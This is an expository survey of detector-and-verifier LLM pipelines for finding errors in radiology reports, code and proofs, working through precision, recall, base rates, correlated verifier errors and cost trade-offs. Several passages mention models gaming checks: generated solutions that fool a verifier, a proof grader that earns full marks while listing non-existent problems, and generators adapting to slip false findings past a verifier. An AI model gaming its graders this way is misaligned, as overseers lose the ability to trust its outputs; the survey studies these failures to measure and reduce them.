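# Detector and verifier loops for reducing false positives and hallucinations in LLM analysis

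## What a detector and verifier loop is

A detector and verifier loop uses large language models (LLMs) to look for mistakes in material such as medical reports, a code base, a mathematical proof or another model's answer. The first stage, the detector, searches the material and proposes findings. A finding (or candidate) is one specific claim that something is wrong at a stated place. The second stage, the verifier, decides whether a finding is real. In some systems the detector then runs again, and it may use the results of the first round of verification. Detectors are also called proposers, hunters or generators, and verifiers are also called validators, critics or reviewers.

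Developers split searching and judging into two stages because the two tasks have conflicting goals. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of two GPT-4 prompts for proofreading radiology reports. The prompt that caught more errors also raised more false alarms, and a score combining the two measures stayed the same. With two stages, developers can set the detector to flag anything that might be an error, assuming the verifier will remove the false alarms. They still have to measure how many false alarms the verifier removes and how many real errors it discards with them.

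### One report, three stages

Suppose a hospital runs such a system over its radiology reports. Each report has a body, which describes what the images show, and a closing impression for the doctor who ordered the scan. In one report, the body describes a stone in the left kidney, but the impression mentions one in the right kidney. The same report says no masses are visible in the low pelvis and later lists metastases in the pelvic bones.

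The detector receives the report and an instruction describing the errors to look for. It returns two findings, each with the relevant sentences and a reason. The first is that the report places the kidney stone on different sides in different sentences, which is a real error. The second is that the pelvis both has and does not have tumours, which is a false alarm that Kim and colleagues encountered in a real report. The radiologist had described the pelvic cavity and the pelvic bones separately, so the two sentences are compatible.

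The verifier receives one finding at a time, together with the report. It returns a verdict of keep or discard, usually with a reason and sometimes with a severity rating. A good verifier keeps the kidney finding and discards the other, so a person sees one alert instead of two. But if the report also gave a cyst as 9 mm in one place and 9 cm in another, and the detector overlooked the mismatch, the verifier would have nothing to check, and the error would stay missed unless another search found it.

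If a loop sends anything back to the detector, it sends the verdicts and the reasons for them. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) searched for defects in open-source software using successive waves of detectors. Later waves received the candidates that had survived review, the candidates that had been rejected, and the reasoning that separated them. In the hospital example, a second pass would start with the information that cavity and bone are separate things and that side mismatches are worth checking.

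In mathematics, the verifier's feedback often goes to the model that wrote the proof rather than to the detector. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a proof-writing system called Rethlas, whose verifier returns a list of critical errors, gaps and repair hints. The model uses the list to revise its proof until the verifier reports no errors and no gaps, so the loop repairs the text instead of searching it again for errors. Other systems send no feedback. The radiology pipeline of Kim and colleagues runs once and passes its alerts to a human reader, so it is not strictly a loop.

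### Origins

Verifiers were first used to pick answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had one model write 100 solutions to a grade-school maths problem, trained a second model to score them, and returned the top-scoring one. This improved results about as much as making the model thirty times larger. When they generated more than 400 solutions per problem, results got worse, which they attributed to solutions that fool the verifier.

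From 2023, researchers mostly prompted existing models to check their own output. Agarwal credits Reflexion and Self-Refine with establishing self-critique by a single model. *EdgeJury* (2026) describes two related methods. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers and looks for disagreement among them, while RARR retrieves evidence and rewrites the answer to fit it. Chain-of-Verification, from the same period, has a model answer questions that check its own draft.

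Most pipelines that list errors and check them one by one date from 2025 and 2026. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), the verifier writes a bug report on each solution, and the pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks in a row. Commercial code scanners now check individual findings too. OpenAI's *Codex Security* validates likely vulnerabilities in an isolated environment before showing them to a user, and Anthropic's *Claude Security* re-examines each result to prove or disprove it.

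### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

From here on, "positive" means "flagged as an error". An item, such as a report, may or may not contain an error, and the system may or may not flag it.

| | The system flags it | The system stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| There is an error | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| There is no error | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

A false negative occurs when the detector misses an error or when the verifier rejects an error that the detector found. The person reading the final output cannot tell which happened.

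Four rates follow from the table.

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors, TP / (TP + FP). Medical papers call it positive predictive value.
- Recall is the share of real errors that the system flags, TP / (TP + FN). Medical papers call it sensitivity.
- Specificity is the share of sound items that the system leaves alone, TN / (TN + FP). One minus specificity is the false positive rate.
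- Prevalence is the share of all items that contain an error, (TP + FN) divided by the total.

The verifier has two rates, both measured on the findings that reach it. Retention is the share of true findings it keeps, and the pass-through rate is the share of false findings it keeps. If the detector sends it 10 true and 90 false findings, and it keeps 9 of the true ones and 18 of the false ones, retention is 90% and the pass-through rate is 20%.

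These definitions raise two practical problems. First, the unit of counting varies. Kim and colleagues count reports, so a flagged report that contains a real error is a true positive. A code scanner counts findings, and nobody can say how many non-errors a code base contains. Without a clear number of true negatives, specificity can't be calculated, though precision still can. Second, recall requires a full count of the real errors, including those that every system missed. In the radiology study, the reviewers read only the reports that a model had flagged, so the results give errors found per 1,000 reports but not recall.

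### Why rare errors mean many false alarms

If 1% of 1,000 reports contain an error, a detector that catches every error and has a specificity of 90% will flag the 10 bad reports and 10% of the 990 sound ones, which is 99. Its precision is 10 / 109, or 9%. A reader gets about ten false alarms for each true error, an example that Kim and colleagues use to explain why proofreading models disappoint in practice.

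In general, with prevalence $\pi$, recall $R$ and specificity $s$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)(1-s)}.$$

Keeping the same detector ($R = 1$, $s = 0.9$) and changing only the material gives very different results:

| Prevalence | True findings per 1,000 items | False alarms per 1,000 items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 5% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
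| 15% | 150 | 85 | 64% |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 91% |

Better recall cannot help in the 1% row, because recall is already perfect. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate must fall a long way, to about the same level as the prevalence, here 1%. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate must be.

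Results on real reports are much as the formula predicts. In *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4 over 10,000 head CT reports that physicians had considered error-free. The model found 96 errors at a precision of 5% (the later radiology paper quotes 6%), which implies between 1,500 and 1,800 false alarms and a specificity in the low eighties. On a smaller set that mixed untouched reports with copies containing planted errors, the same model had caught 84% of interpretive errors and 89% of factual ones. Those recall figures are good, but they don't show how many alarms a hospital would have to read per real error. Of the false alarms, 14% were still potentially useful to the radiologist.

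Prevalence also varies by setting. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites error rates as high as 15% to 20% in busy Chinese hospitals, compared with 1% in the example above. Part of the gap must come from differences in what counts as an error and whether someone has already reviewed the reports. Comparing two systems' precision is of little use unless their test sets have similar prevalence.

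Software maintainers have also had problems with low precision. According to Agarwal, the curl project permanently closed its bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report flaws, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

### Three places where hallucination enters

A hallucination is content that a model states as fact without support in its evidence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then extended it to any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. Support is the more useful test for a verifier, because it can check a claim against a document more easily than against the world.

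The material under analysis may itself contain hallucinations, such as a chatbot's citation of a court case that does not exist. When a detector is looking for these hallucinations, flagging one is a true positive.

The detector can also invent an error. In security work, it may make up a line of code or a condition for an attack. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that such inventions can turn harmless code into a misleading disclosure. They are easy to overlook when the overall verdict is right. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 30.3% of LLMs' correct vulnerability verdicts rested on hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning. Scoring only the verdicts counts these cases as successes, even though the findings should count as false positives because the stated defect is not there.

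*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how training can reward the same fault. A model that grades flawed proofs can earn full marks by predicting the right score while listing problems that do not exist. The remedy was a second model that checks whether the listed problems are real. (The paper calls the grader a "verifier" and the second model a "meta-verifier"; in the vocabulary used here they are detector and verifier.)

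Last, the verifier can invent a reason to confirm or dismiss a finding. In Agarwal's campaign, ten reviewing agents unanimously confirmed a serious cryptographic flaw in OpenSSL that did not exist, and only a test of the compiled program disproved it. Reviewers also unanimously rejected a flaw in the lcms2 colour library that turned out to be real and received a public vulnerability number.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) asked one model, deepseek-chat, to check claims about code. The model rejected 45% of the true claims that something was wrong, but only 2% of the true claims that the code was safe. A verifier with the same bias would reduce false alarms but also discard a large share of the real errors.

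*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests how the two mistakes arise. On a set of grid puzzles, judges who wrongly accepted an answer had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule without testing it against the puzzle. Judges who wrongly rejected an answer had typically worked out a slightly wrong rule of their own and argued from it. If verifiers of findings behave the same way, a dismissal's length and apparent care are not evidence that it is right.

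### What other papers call "positive"

The puzzle study counts an accepted answer as the positive case, and so do many papers on checking proofs. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, who present a proof-checking system called OSVerify, treat a valid solution as positive. Their "false negative" is a valid proof that the system rejects, which in error-detection terms is a false alarm. The conversion is a swap:

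| Rate when a valid proof is positive | What it measures | Rate when an error is positive |
|---|---|---|
| true positive rate | valid proofs passed | specificity |
| false negative rate | valid proofs rejected | false positive rate |
| true negative rate | flawed proofs rejected | recall |
| false positive rate | flawed proofs passed | 1 − recall |
| share of proofs that are valid | | 1 − prevalence |

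When valid proofs count as positive, a checker with a true negative rate of 80% at a false negative rate of 5% has, in this report's usage, a recall of 80% at a specificity of 95%. These rates are counted per proof, so a checker that rejects a flawed proof for an imaginary reason still gets credit. Precision doesn't translate as directly, because under that convention it is the share of passed proofs that are valid, which doesn't measure how many of the alarms were real.

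Papers on mathematics don't agree on what "false positive" means. Liu writes of "verifier false positives" for wrong statements that a verifier let through, and Cobbe and colleagues use the term for solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. This report counts both as missed errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for proof checking, uses "false positives" for issues that a checker wrongly raises, as the medical and security papers do. Nie and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. They count a valid solution as positive when they score the whole system, but when they train the part that judges single errors, they label an error as positive if it is serious enough to invalidate the proof.

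## How errors combine across the stages

In this example, a system examines 10,000 items, 100 of which contain a real error. Its detector has 90% recall and 90% specificity, so it finds 90 of the errors but also flags 990 of the 9,900 sound items. Precision is therefore 90 / 1,080, or 8.3%. A verifier then keeps 95% of the true findings (its retention) and 20% of the false ones (its pass-through rate). This leaves 85.5 true findings and 198 false ones, which raises precision to 30.2%. These numbers, and any calculated from them below, are illustrative, and fractional counts are averages over many batches.

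### The ceiling on recall

Ten of the 100 errors never reach the verifier, and it discards 4.5 of the 90 that do. With detector recall $R$ and retention $t$,

$$\text{final recall} = R \times t = 0.90 \times 0.95 = 85.5\%.$$

The verifier can only keep or discard the real errors the detector finds, so final recall can't exceed the detector's 90%. Raising recall requires improving the search or running it again.

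*Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) states the same limit for web security scanners. On 200 test cases with 87 real vulnerabilities, a conventional scanner found 70 and raised 21 false alarms. The language model GLM-4 then checked each finding, using the paper's main prompt, and kept 54 of the 70 real vulnerabilities (77.1%) and 11 of the 21 false alarms. Recall therefore fell from 80.5% to 80.5% × 77.1% = 62.1%.

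The product is exact only if $t$ is the retention on this detector's own findings. A figure from another benchmark may be too high or too low. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two medical tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among patients who were positive on the first than among patients in general. A verifier may likewise do well on the obvious errors that the detector finds and badly on the subtle ones that it misses, so a general benchmark may understate $t$. For pass-through, such a benchmark may make the verifier look better than it is, because one model has already mistaken the detector's false findings for real errors. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, therefore insists on measuring false acceptances on the generator's own mistakes rather than on synthetic ones.

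### Multiplying the odds

The effect on precision is easiest to follow in odds, meaning true findings divided by false ones. If $T$ true and $F$ false findings reach a verifier with retention $t$ and pass-through rate $f$, then $Tt$ and $Ff$ come out, and

$$\text{odds after} = \frac{Tt}{Ff} = \frac{T}{F} \times \frac{t}{f}.$$

In the example, the odds that a finding is true start at 90 to 990, or 1 to 11. The verifier multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, which gives 0.432, so precision is 0.432 / 1.432 = 30.2%, as before. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves this rule for any accept-or-reject check. A verifier that keeps true and false findings at the same rate has a ratio of 1 and leaves precision unchanged, however many findings it rejects.

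Most of the room for improvement is in the pass-through rate. Raising retention from 95% to 100% would increase the multiplier only from 4.75 to 5 and bring precision to 31%. Halving the pass-through rate to 10% would double the multiplier and bring precision to 46%.

The detector follows the same rule. Before any search, the odds that an item contains an error are 1 to 99. The detector multiplies these odds by its recall divided by its false positive rate, 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, which gives the 1 to 11 above. A ratio of 9 is realistic for at least one task. *HALLMARK (2026)*, a benchmark for tools that flag invented citations, reports that the best independent language model reaches a precision of about 16% if 2% of citations are invented, which implies a ratio of about 9.

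Multiplying ratios measured separately assumes that the two stages err independently. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives real data that show how far off the result can be. Doctors in Oxford gave the same stool test for bowel cancer twice to 1,309 patients with symptoms, ten of whom had cancer. The first test caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 129 of the other 1,299, so its recall and specificity were both about 90%, like the illustrative detector's.

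With the second test as the verifier, 63 of the 129 false positives passed, compared with about 13 if the two tests' errors were independent. Anything else that causes bleeding can set off both tests. The second test also kept eight of the nine cancers, so it multiplied the odds of cancer by about 1.8 and raised precision from 6.5% to 11%. With independent errors, it would have multiplied the odds by about 9 and raised precision to 39%. Ten cancers are too few to say much about retention, but the result for false positives is clear enough.

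### Adding a second search pass

Suppose the detector searches the example items again and finds 5 of the 10 errors it missed, along with 300 new false findings. The same verifier keeps 4.75 of the 5 and 60 of the 300.

| Illustrative figures | True findings | False findings | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass, unverified | 90 | 990 | 90% | 8.3% |
| First pass, verified | 85.5 | 198 | 85.5% | 30.2% |
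| New in second pass, unverified | 5 | 300 | | 1.6% |
| New in second pass, verified | 4.75 | 60 | | 7.3% |
| Both passes, verified | 90.25 | 258 | 90.25% | 25.9% |

Recall rises by almost five points and precision falls by more than four. The second pass flags only 3.4% of the sound items that the first pass left unflagged, while the first pass flagged 10% of all sound items. But the first pass has already caught most of the errors. Only 10 of the 8,920 items it left unflagged contain one, a prevalence of 0.11%, so the base-rate problem is worse in the second pass.

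How many of the missed errors a second pass finds depends on how much it repeats the first. With independent errors, a detector with 90% recall would find nine of the ten. For two passes with equal recall $R$ and correlation $\rho$ between their results on real errors, the formula that Fanshawe and colleagues give for counting either positive becomes

$$\text{combined recall} = 1 - \left[(1-R)^2 + \rho R(1-R)\right].$$

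Finding five of the ten gives a combined recall of 95% and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. In the Oxford data, the second test also missed the one cancer that the first test missed, and it gave positive results for 48 more healthy patients.

Further passes run into a limit. Gutiérrez (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, models several critics from one family, some of whose members' blind spots are common to all. If a share $c$ of errors is invisible to the whole family and each critic independently catches a share $s$ of the rest, then $m$ critics together miss

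$$c + (1-c)(1-s)^m.$$

If 3 of the 100 illustrative errors were invisible in this way, no number of passes would find more than 97. More passes would also add false alarms. Five independent passes at 90% specificity would flag about 4,050 of the sound items (41%) at least once.

The table also assumes that the verifier's pass-through rate stays at 20%. That is doubtful when the second pass receives the first round of verdicts, since a detector given the reasons its findings failed may word new ones in ways that get through. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops (2026)* warns that a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances once the generator adapts to it. If pass-through on the new findings were 40%, there would be 318 false findings in total and precision would fall to 22%.

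### Asking the verifier more than once

Some pipelines require several confirmations, like the olympiad system that accepts a proof only after five clean checks in a row. If the same rule were applied to findings and the checks were independent, $0.95^5$ = 77% of true findings and $0.2^5$ = 0.03% of false ones would pass. This would remove almost every false alarm, but also 20 of the 90 true findings.

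Independence is again the doubtful part. Suppose instead that 5% of the false findings, 49.5 of the 990, are so plausible that they fool every copy of the verifier, and that each copy passes 15.8% of the others. A single check still passes 20% overall, so one round of testing would show no difference between this verifier and the independent one. After $k$ checks, however, the pass-through rate is

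$$f_k = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.158^k,$$

which never drops below 5%.

| Confirmations required (illustrative) | True findings kept | False findings kept, independent | Precision | False findings kept, 5% fool every copy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5 | 198 | 30.2% | 198 | 30.2% |
| 2 | 81.2 | 39.6 | 67.2% | 72.9 | 52.7% |
| 3 | 77.2 | 7.9 | 90.7% | 53.2 | 59.2% |
| 4 | 73.3 | 1.6 | 97.9% | 50.1 | 59.4% |
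| 5 | 69.6 | 0.3 | 99.5% | 49.6 | 58.4% |

Precision in the last column peaks at four confirmations and then falls. By that point, almost all the remaining false findings are ones that no copy will reject, while each new check still discards 5% of the true ones.

More true findings may survive than this, because rejections can be correlated too. If every copy rejects the same 4.5 true findings, retention stays at 95% however many checks there are. A real verifier will probably retain between 77% and 95% of true findings after five checks.

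Han works out the general case, in which each wrong candidate has its own chance of passing a check. The wrong candidates that survive the early checks are mostly those with a high chance of passing, so later checks remove a smaller share of them. In one of Han's calculated examples, half the candidates are wrong, a check passes 30% of the wrong ones on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong candidate is 0.3. Precision after five checks is 95.3%, compared with 99.8% if the verdicts were independent, which means the share of accepted candidates that are wrong is about twenty times as large. When the checks also reject a third of the right candidates on average, precision peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty.

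Two verdicts per item are enough to estimate the correlation. In the illustrative case, a developer would run the verifier twice on known false findings. If the checks are independent, 4% should pass both times, compared with 7.4% if some findings always pass. The floor is much harder to measure. In Han's simulations, fifty verdicts per item were enough to distinguish candidates that always pass from those that pass 97% of the time, but five were not.

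A majority vote discards fewer true findings. With five independent checks and three votes needed, retention rises to 99.9% and pass-through falls to 5.8%, which leaves 89.9 true and 57 false findings. Both precision and recall are better than with one check, though recall remains just below the detector's 90%. If every copy wrongly accepts the same 5% of false findings, 78 get through instead of 57.

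Voting can also lower precision, because it amplifies whatever most of the votes favour. By the odds formula, this happens when extra votes raise pass-through by a larger factor than retention. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested this condition on model answers judged by eight language models. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing one call to a random judge with the majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly confirmed them. The harm was small, since the share of problems solved changed by at most 0.3 points, but the extra calls brought no benefit.

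On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of solved questions by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. So the value of repeated votes depends on the material as well as the judges, and how strongly different models share their errors has to be measured.

### When a verifier pays

A verifier removes $F(1-f)$ false alarms and discards $T(1-t)$ true findings. Let a false alarm cost $c_a$, mainly a reviewer's time, and a missed error cost $c_m$. The verifier pays when the first saving exceeds the second loss:

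$$c_a F(1-f) > c_m T(1-t), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{c_m}{c_a} < \frac{F}{T}\times\frac{1-f}{1-t}.$$

The illustrative verifier removes 792 false alarms and loses 4.5 true findings, which is 176 to 1. It is worth having unless missing one error is as bad as reading more than 176 false alarms. (Running the verifier costs something as well. That cost, multiplied by the 1,080 findings it has to check, belongs on the side of the losses.)

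Because of the factor $F/T$, the same verifier can be worth using on one set of material but not on another. If half of the 10,000 items contained an error, the detector would send 4,500 true and 500 false findings. The verifier would remove 400 false alarms and lose 225 real errors. Few users would accept removing only 1.8 false alarms for each real error lost.

This is roughly what happened in Sun and colleagues' test, where 44% of the cases were real vulnerabilities. Their verifier removed 10 false alarms and discarded 16 true findings. Precision still rose from 77% to 83%, so the verifier looks successful if judged by precision alone. By the break-even rule, it is worth using only if a false alarm does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a missed vulnerability. If a verifier with the same retention and pass-through rates were applied to the illustrative detector, which produces 11 false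 findings per true one, it would remove about 23 false alarms for each true finding lost.

An additional confirmation is worthwhile if the false alarms it removes would do more harm than losing the true findings it discards. With independent checks, the first removes 176 false alarms for each true finding it loses, the second 37, the third 8, the fourth 1.6 and the fifth 0.35. The fifth check removes 1.3 false alarms but discards 3.7 true findings. A second search pass adds 4.75 true findings and 60 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed error is worse than about 13 false alarms, leaving aside the resources the search uses.

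Medical researchers have a standard way to put such trade-offs on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. The doctor thereby treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Dividing the false positives by this exchange rate and subtracting the result from the true positives gives the net benefit. Here it is for the illustrative system at two exchange rates, with independent checks:

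| Set-up (illustrative) | True findings | False findings | Net benefit, 9 false alarms per missed error | Net benefit, 50 per missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 990 | −20 | 70.2 |
| One verifier check | 85.5 | 198 | 63.5 | 81.5 |
| One check and a second search pass | 90.25 | 258 | 61.6 | 85.1 |
| Two confirmations | 81.2 | 39.6 | 76.8 | 80.4 |
| Three confirmations | 77.2 | 7.9 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
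| Five confirmations | 69.6 | 0.3 | 69.6 | 69.6 |

If one true finding is worth 9 false alarms, the unverified detector is worse than no detector, and requiring two confirmations is the best set-up in the table. A third check removes only 8 false alarms for each true finding it loses, just under the 9 needed to justify it. If one true finding is worth 50 false alarms, a single check with a second search pass is best. Requiring five confirmations gives 99.5% precision but is never the best choice in the table.

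Much of the research on verifiers uses measures that leave out the discarded findings. *When Does Verification Pay Off? (2025)* defines a verifier's gain as the precision of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of the model that wrote them. This makes sense when the model can keep trying until an answer passes, because rejecting a right answer only leads to another attempt. A detector usually doesn't get another attempt at a finding, so a real error that the verifier rejects is usually lost. The five confirmations would have a gain of 91 points by this measure, despite losing a fifth of the real errors that the detector had found.

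Iyengar shows that adding a verifier can lower the success rate when there is no retry. Coding agents resolved 32.5% of a set of real software issues when they submitted their only attempt unchecked. That fell to 25.1% when a verifier screened the attempt first, because it rejected some correct fixes and nothing replaced them.

Setting a penalty for each false alarm also assumes that someone reads every alert. Reviewer capacity, which *HALLMARK* lists as a separate consideration, can change the ranking. If reviewers have time for only 100 of the illustrative alerts, picked at random, they will find 8 real errors from the detector alone and 30 after one verifier check. With a second search pass they will find 26, because the new false alarms displace true findings from the first pass. Requiring three independent confirmations would leave only 85 alerts to read, 77 of them real.

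## The detector: searching widely for candidate errors

Developers usually tell the detector to report doubtful cases, since its recall limits that of the whole system. In their proof-checking system OSVerify, for example, Nie and colleagues instruct the model to "err toward flagging" when a proof depends on a step that clearly lacks justification.

Developers limit which suspicions the model should report. It has to quote the passage it objects to, explain what is wrong with it and show how the error undermines the conclusion. It should ignore typos and routine algebra that a competent reader could fill in. These rules give the verifier a definite claim to test. But telling the model to report more only lowers its threshold for reporting what it has already noticed. To help it find errors it would otherwise overlook, developers also have to change what it reads and how often.

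### Reading a proof whole and in parts

OSVerify's detector works through a proof in four steps:

1. The model chooses a suitable boundary and splits the proof into two consecutive parts.
2. It splits each part in the same way, until it reaches a set depth or judges a part too small to divide.
3. A separate call to the model looks for errors in each part at each level, and one more call does the same for the whole proof. Every call includes the problem and the complete proof.
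4. The system merges identical proposals and passes the rest to the verifier, which judges each one separately.

At depth two, this means up to seven readings: one of the whole proof, one of each half and one of each quarter. If a proof establishes a lemma for positive numbers and later applies it to a negative one, a reading of the whole proof is well suited to catching the mismatch. A reading of one quarter is more likely to catch a wrong sign in a long calculation.

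The detector is given the complete proof even when it checks only one part, because a correct part can look wrong when read alone. For example, a symbol defined on the first page would seem undefined if the detector saw only the third. Only the check of the whole proof may report that the proof is incomplete, because any single part is incomplete by itself.

Nie and colleagues varied the depth and measured how many flawed proofs the full system caught at a fixed limit on false alarms. The number rose at first and then levelled off, with most of the gain reached by depth two. Many of the Putnam competition proofs were too short to divide further, while the longer solutions to research problems left more room to do so. Because the measurement came after verification, it leaves out any real errors that a deeper search may have found but the verifier rejected.

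Even with all these readings, the detector can be the weaker stage. On Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written solutions to competition problems, OSVerify caught about 85% of the flawed proofs. According to Nie and colleagues, the verifier had already reached the limit set by the detector's coverage, so a better verifier would have added little.

### Dividing up a code base

A proof fits into a single call to a model, but a large code base doesn't, so someone has to decide which detector reads which part. Agarwal ran at least three detectors in parallel and assigned each its own subsystem, such as the code that parses input or manages memory. Each detector also started from different source material: a history of defects in the project and similar ones, a list of the most heavily edited code, the text of a technical standard, or a checklist of common bug types.

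Dividing the search by subsystem gets more of the code read, while giving detectors different source material should make them less likely to overlook the same things. The subsystems in Agarwal's scheme don't overlap, so both detectors may miss a flaw that depends on code in two of them. Agarwal did not test either approach separately or measure recall, so we can't tell from the campaign how much they helped. Each detector also had to argue against its own candidates before reporting them, but reviewers rejected about 79% of the roughly 171 candidates.

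*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what detectors miss. The study tested five specialised LLM-based detectors, four traditional code analysers and two general coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code) on 265 known vulnerabilities. Codex found 62% of them and Claude Code found 72%. Codex missed 44 vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, 40 of them because it either had not recognised which functions mattered or had not examined every place where the code called them. Both agents missed one memory leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines because neither had noticed that `nlmsg_new`, a function specific to the project, allocates memory.

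Li and colleagues then gave the agents a list of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory. On memory leaks, Codex's recall rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. Searching longer does not make up for lacking this kind of knowledge. LLMDFA, a specialised tool, follows every path between the functions that a model has marked as relevant. It took 25 to 33 hours on an average Java project, depending on the model, and found at most one of 39 known vulnerabilities, mainly because the model had marked the wrong functions.

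Developers can also remove text that triggers false findings. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a radiology study, reports that false alarms about mismatched header dates disappeared after a small model removed the headers, but already clean reports benefited little.

### How noisy detectors are on their own

Sun and colleagues also ran six language models as detectors on their 200 web-security cases, without the scanner. The models caught 95.4% to 100% of the vulnerabilities but flagged 49.6% to 85.0% of the harmless cases.

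*MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) widened the search by combining four agents, which examined Python code for security flaws, incorrect behaviour, slow performance and poor style. A warning from either the security or the correctness agent was enough to flag a sample. The system flagged 82.7% of 100 vulnerable samples, but also 85% of 102 samples that programmers had repaired.

A flag multiplies the odds of a real error by the detector's recall divided by its false positive rate, as in the previous section. A ratio of 1 means the flag carries no information.

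| Detector | Source | Recall | False positive rate | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional web scanner | Sun and colleagues | 80.5% | 18.6% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fewest false alarms of the six models | Sun and colleagues | 96.6% | 49.6% | 1.9 |
| GLM-4, most false alarms of the six | Sun and colleagues | 100% | 85.0% | 1.2 |
| MultiVer, one warning enough | Rajan | 82.7% | 85.0% | 0.97 |
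| MultiVer, weighted vote | Rajan | 37.7% | 35.3% | 1.07 |

By this measure, the scanner is a much better detector than any of the models, despite its lower recall. The test may understate the models' performance, since Sun and colleagues built their cases on two training applications that are vulnerable by design, and a model that recognises them may report flaws too readily.

MultiVer did no better than chance at telling vulnerable samples from the rest. Flagging all 202 samples would have caught every vulnerability with a precision of 49.5%, slightly above MultiVer's 48.8%. Rajan argues that high recall justifies the false alarms in a security audit, where a missed flaw can do far more harm than a wasted review. But that only justifies using a detector if it beats flagging everything, and MultiVer did not on these samples. The test was hard, because a repaired function may differ from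 the vulnerable one by a single validation call. Rajan also found that the security agent alone caught 65.7% of the vulnerabilities, 17 percentage points less than the full system. He gives no false positive rate for that agent, so the other agents may have improved detection or simply flagged more code.

Other detectors are less noisy. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false positive rates of 15% to 46% for general models judging single functions, and 9.7% for a model specialised in security.

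Whole projects produce more false alarms, because most of their code is sound. Li and colleagues ran their tools on 24 current open-source projects and examined a sample of 6,442 warnings, of which 5,896 (92%) were false. The share was 98% for IRIS, a specialised detector running on GPT-4; 79% for Claude Code; and 20% for Codex, which issued only 44 warnings. Codex made about 32 tool calls (such as searching or opening files) per warning, compared with 21 for Claude Code. Li and colleagues think this extra checking helps explain Codex's lower share of false alarms. They used Codex to label the warnings, including its own, but people checked 621 of the labels and agreed with 94% of them.

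More recent results suggest that a strong model's findings can be mostly real. Anthropic reports that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings by its Claude Mythos Preview model that were initially rated high or critical. That rate covers the findings that reached reviewers, not the detector's raw output, and it doesn't measure missed flaws. Anthropic also counts bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. VulnCheck, a security company, questions the rate, partly because Anthropic's public list contains more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. It also points to the curl project, where only one of five reported findings proved to be a vulnerability.

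### Why detectors report false errors

Li and colleagues studied 355 warnings by hand to list the causes, then had Codex assign each of the 5,896 false findings to one main cause. The table separates the LLM-based tools, including the two agents, from the traditional analysers.

| Main cause of the false finding | LLM-based tools (4,008 findings) | Traditional tools (1,888 findings) |
|---|---|---|
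| Wrong program point: the tool treats a harmless statement as relevant to security | 75.0% | 38.5% |
| Missed safeguard: the tool overlooks a check, a clean-up step or an initialisation | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Truncated context: the tool leaves out relevant code in another function or file | 8.2% | 28.1% |
| Impossible control flow: the tool joins steps that can't follow one another | 4.7% | 11.3% |
| Ignored types or data structures | 1.4% | 1.1% |
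| Ignored conditions on branches or values | 1.2% | 10.4% |
| Misread language feature | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Departure from the instructions | 0.1% | 0% |

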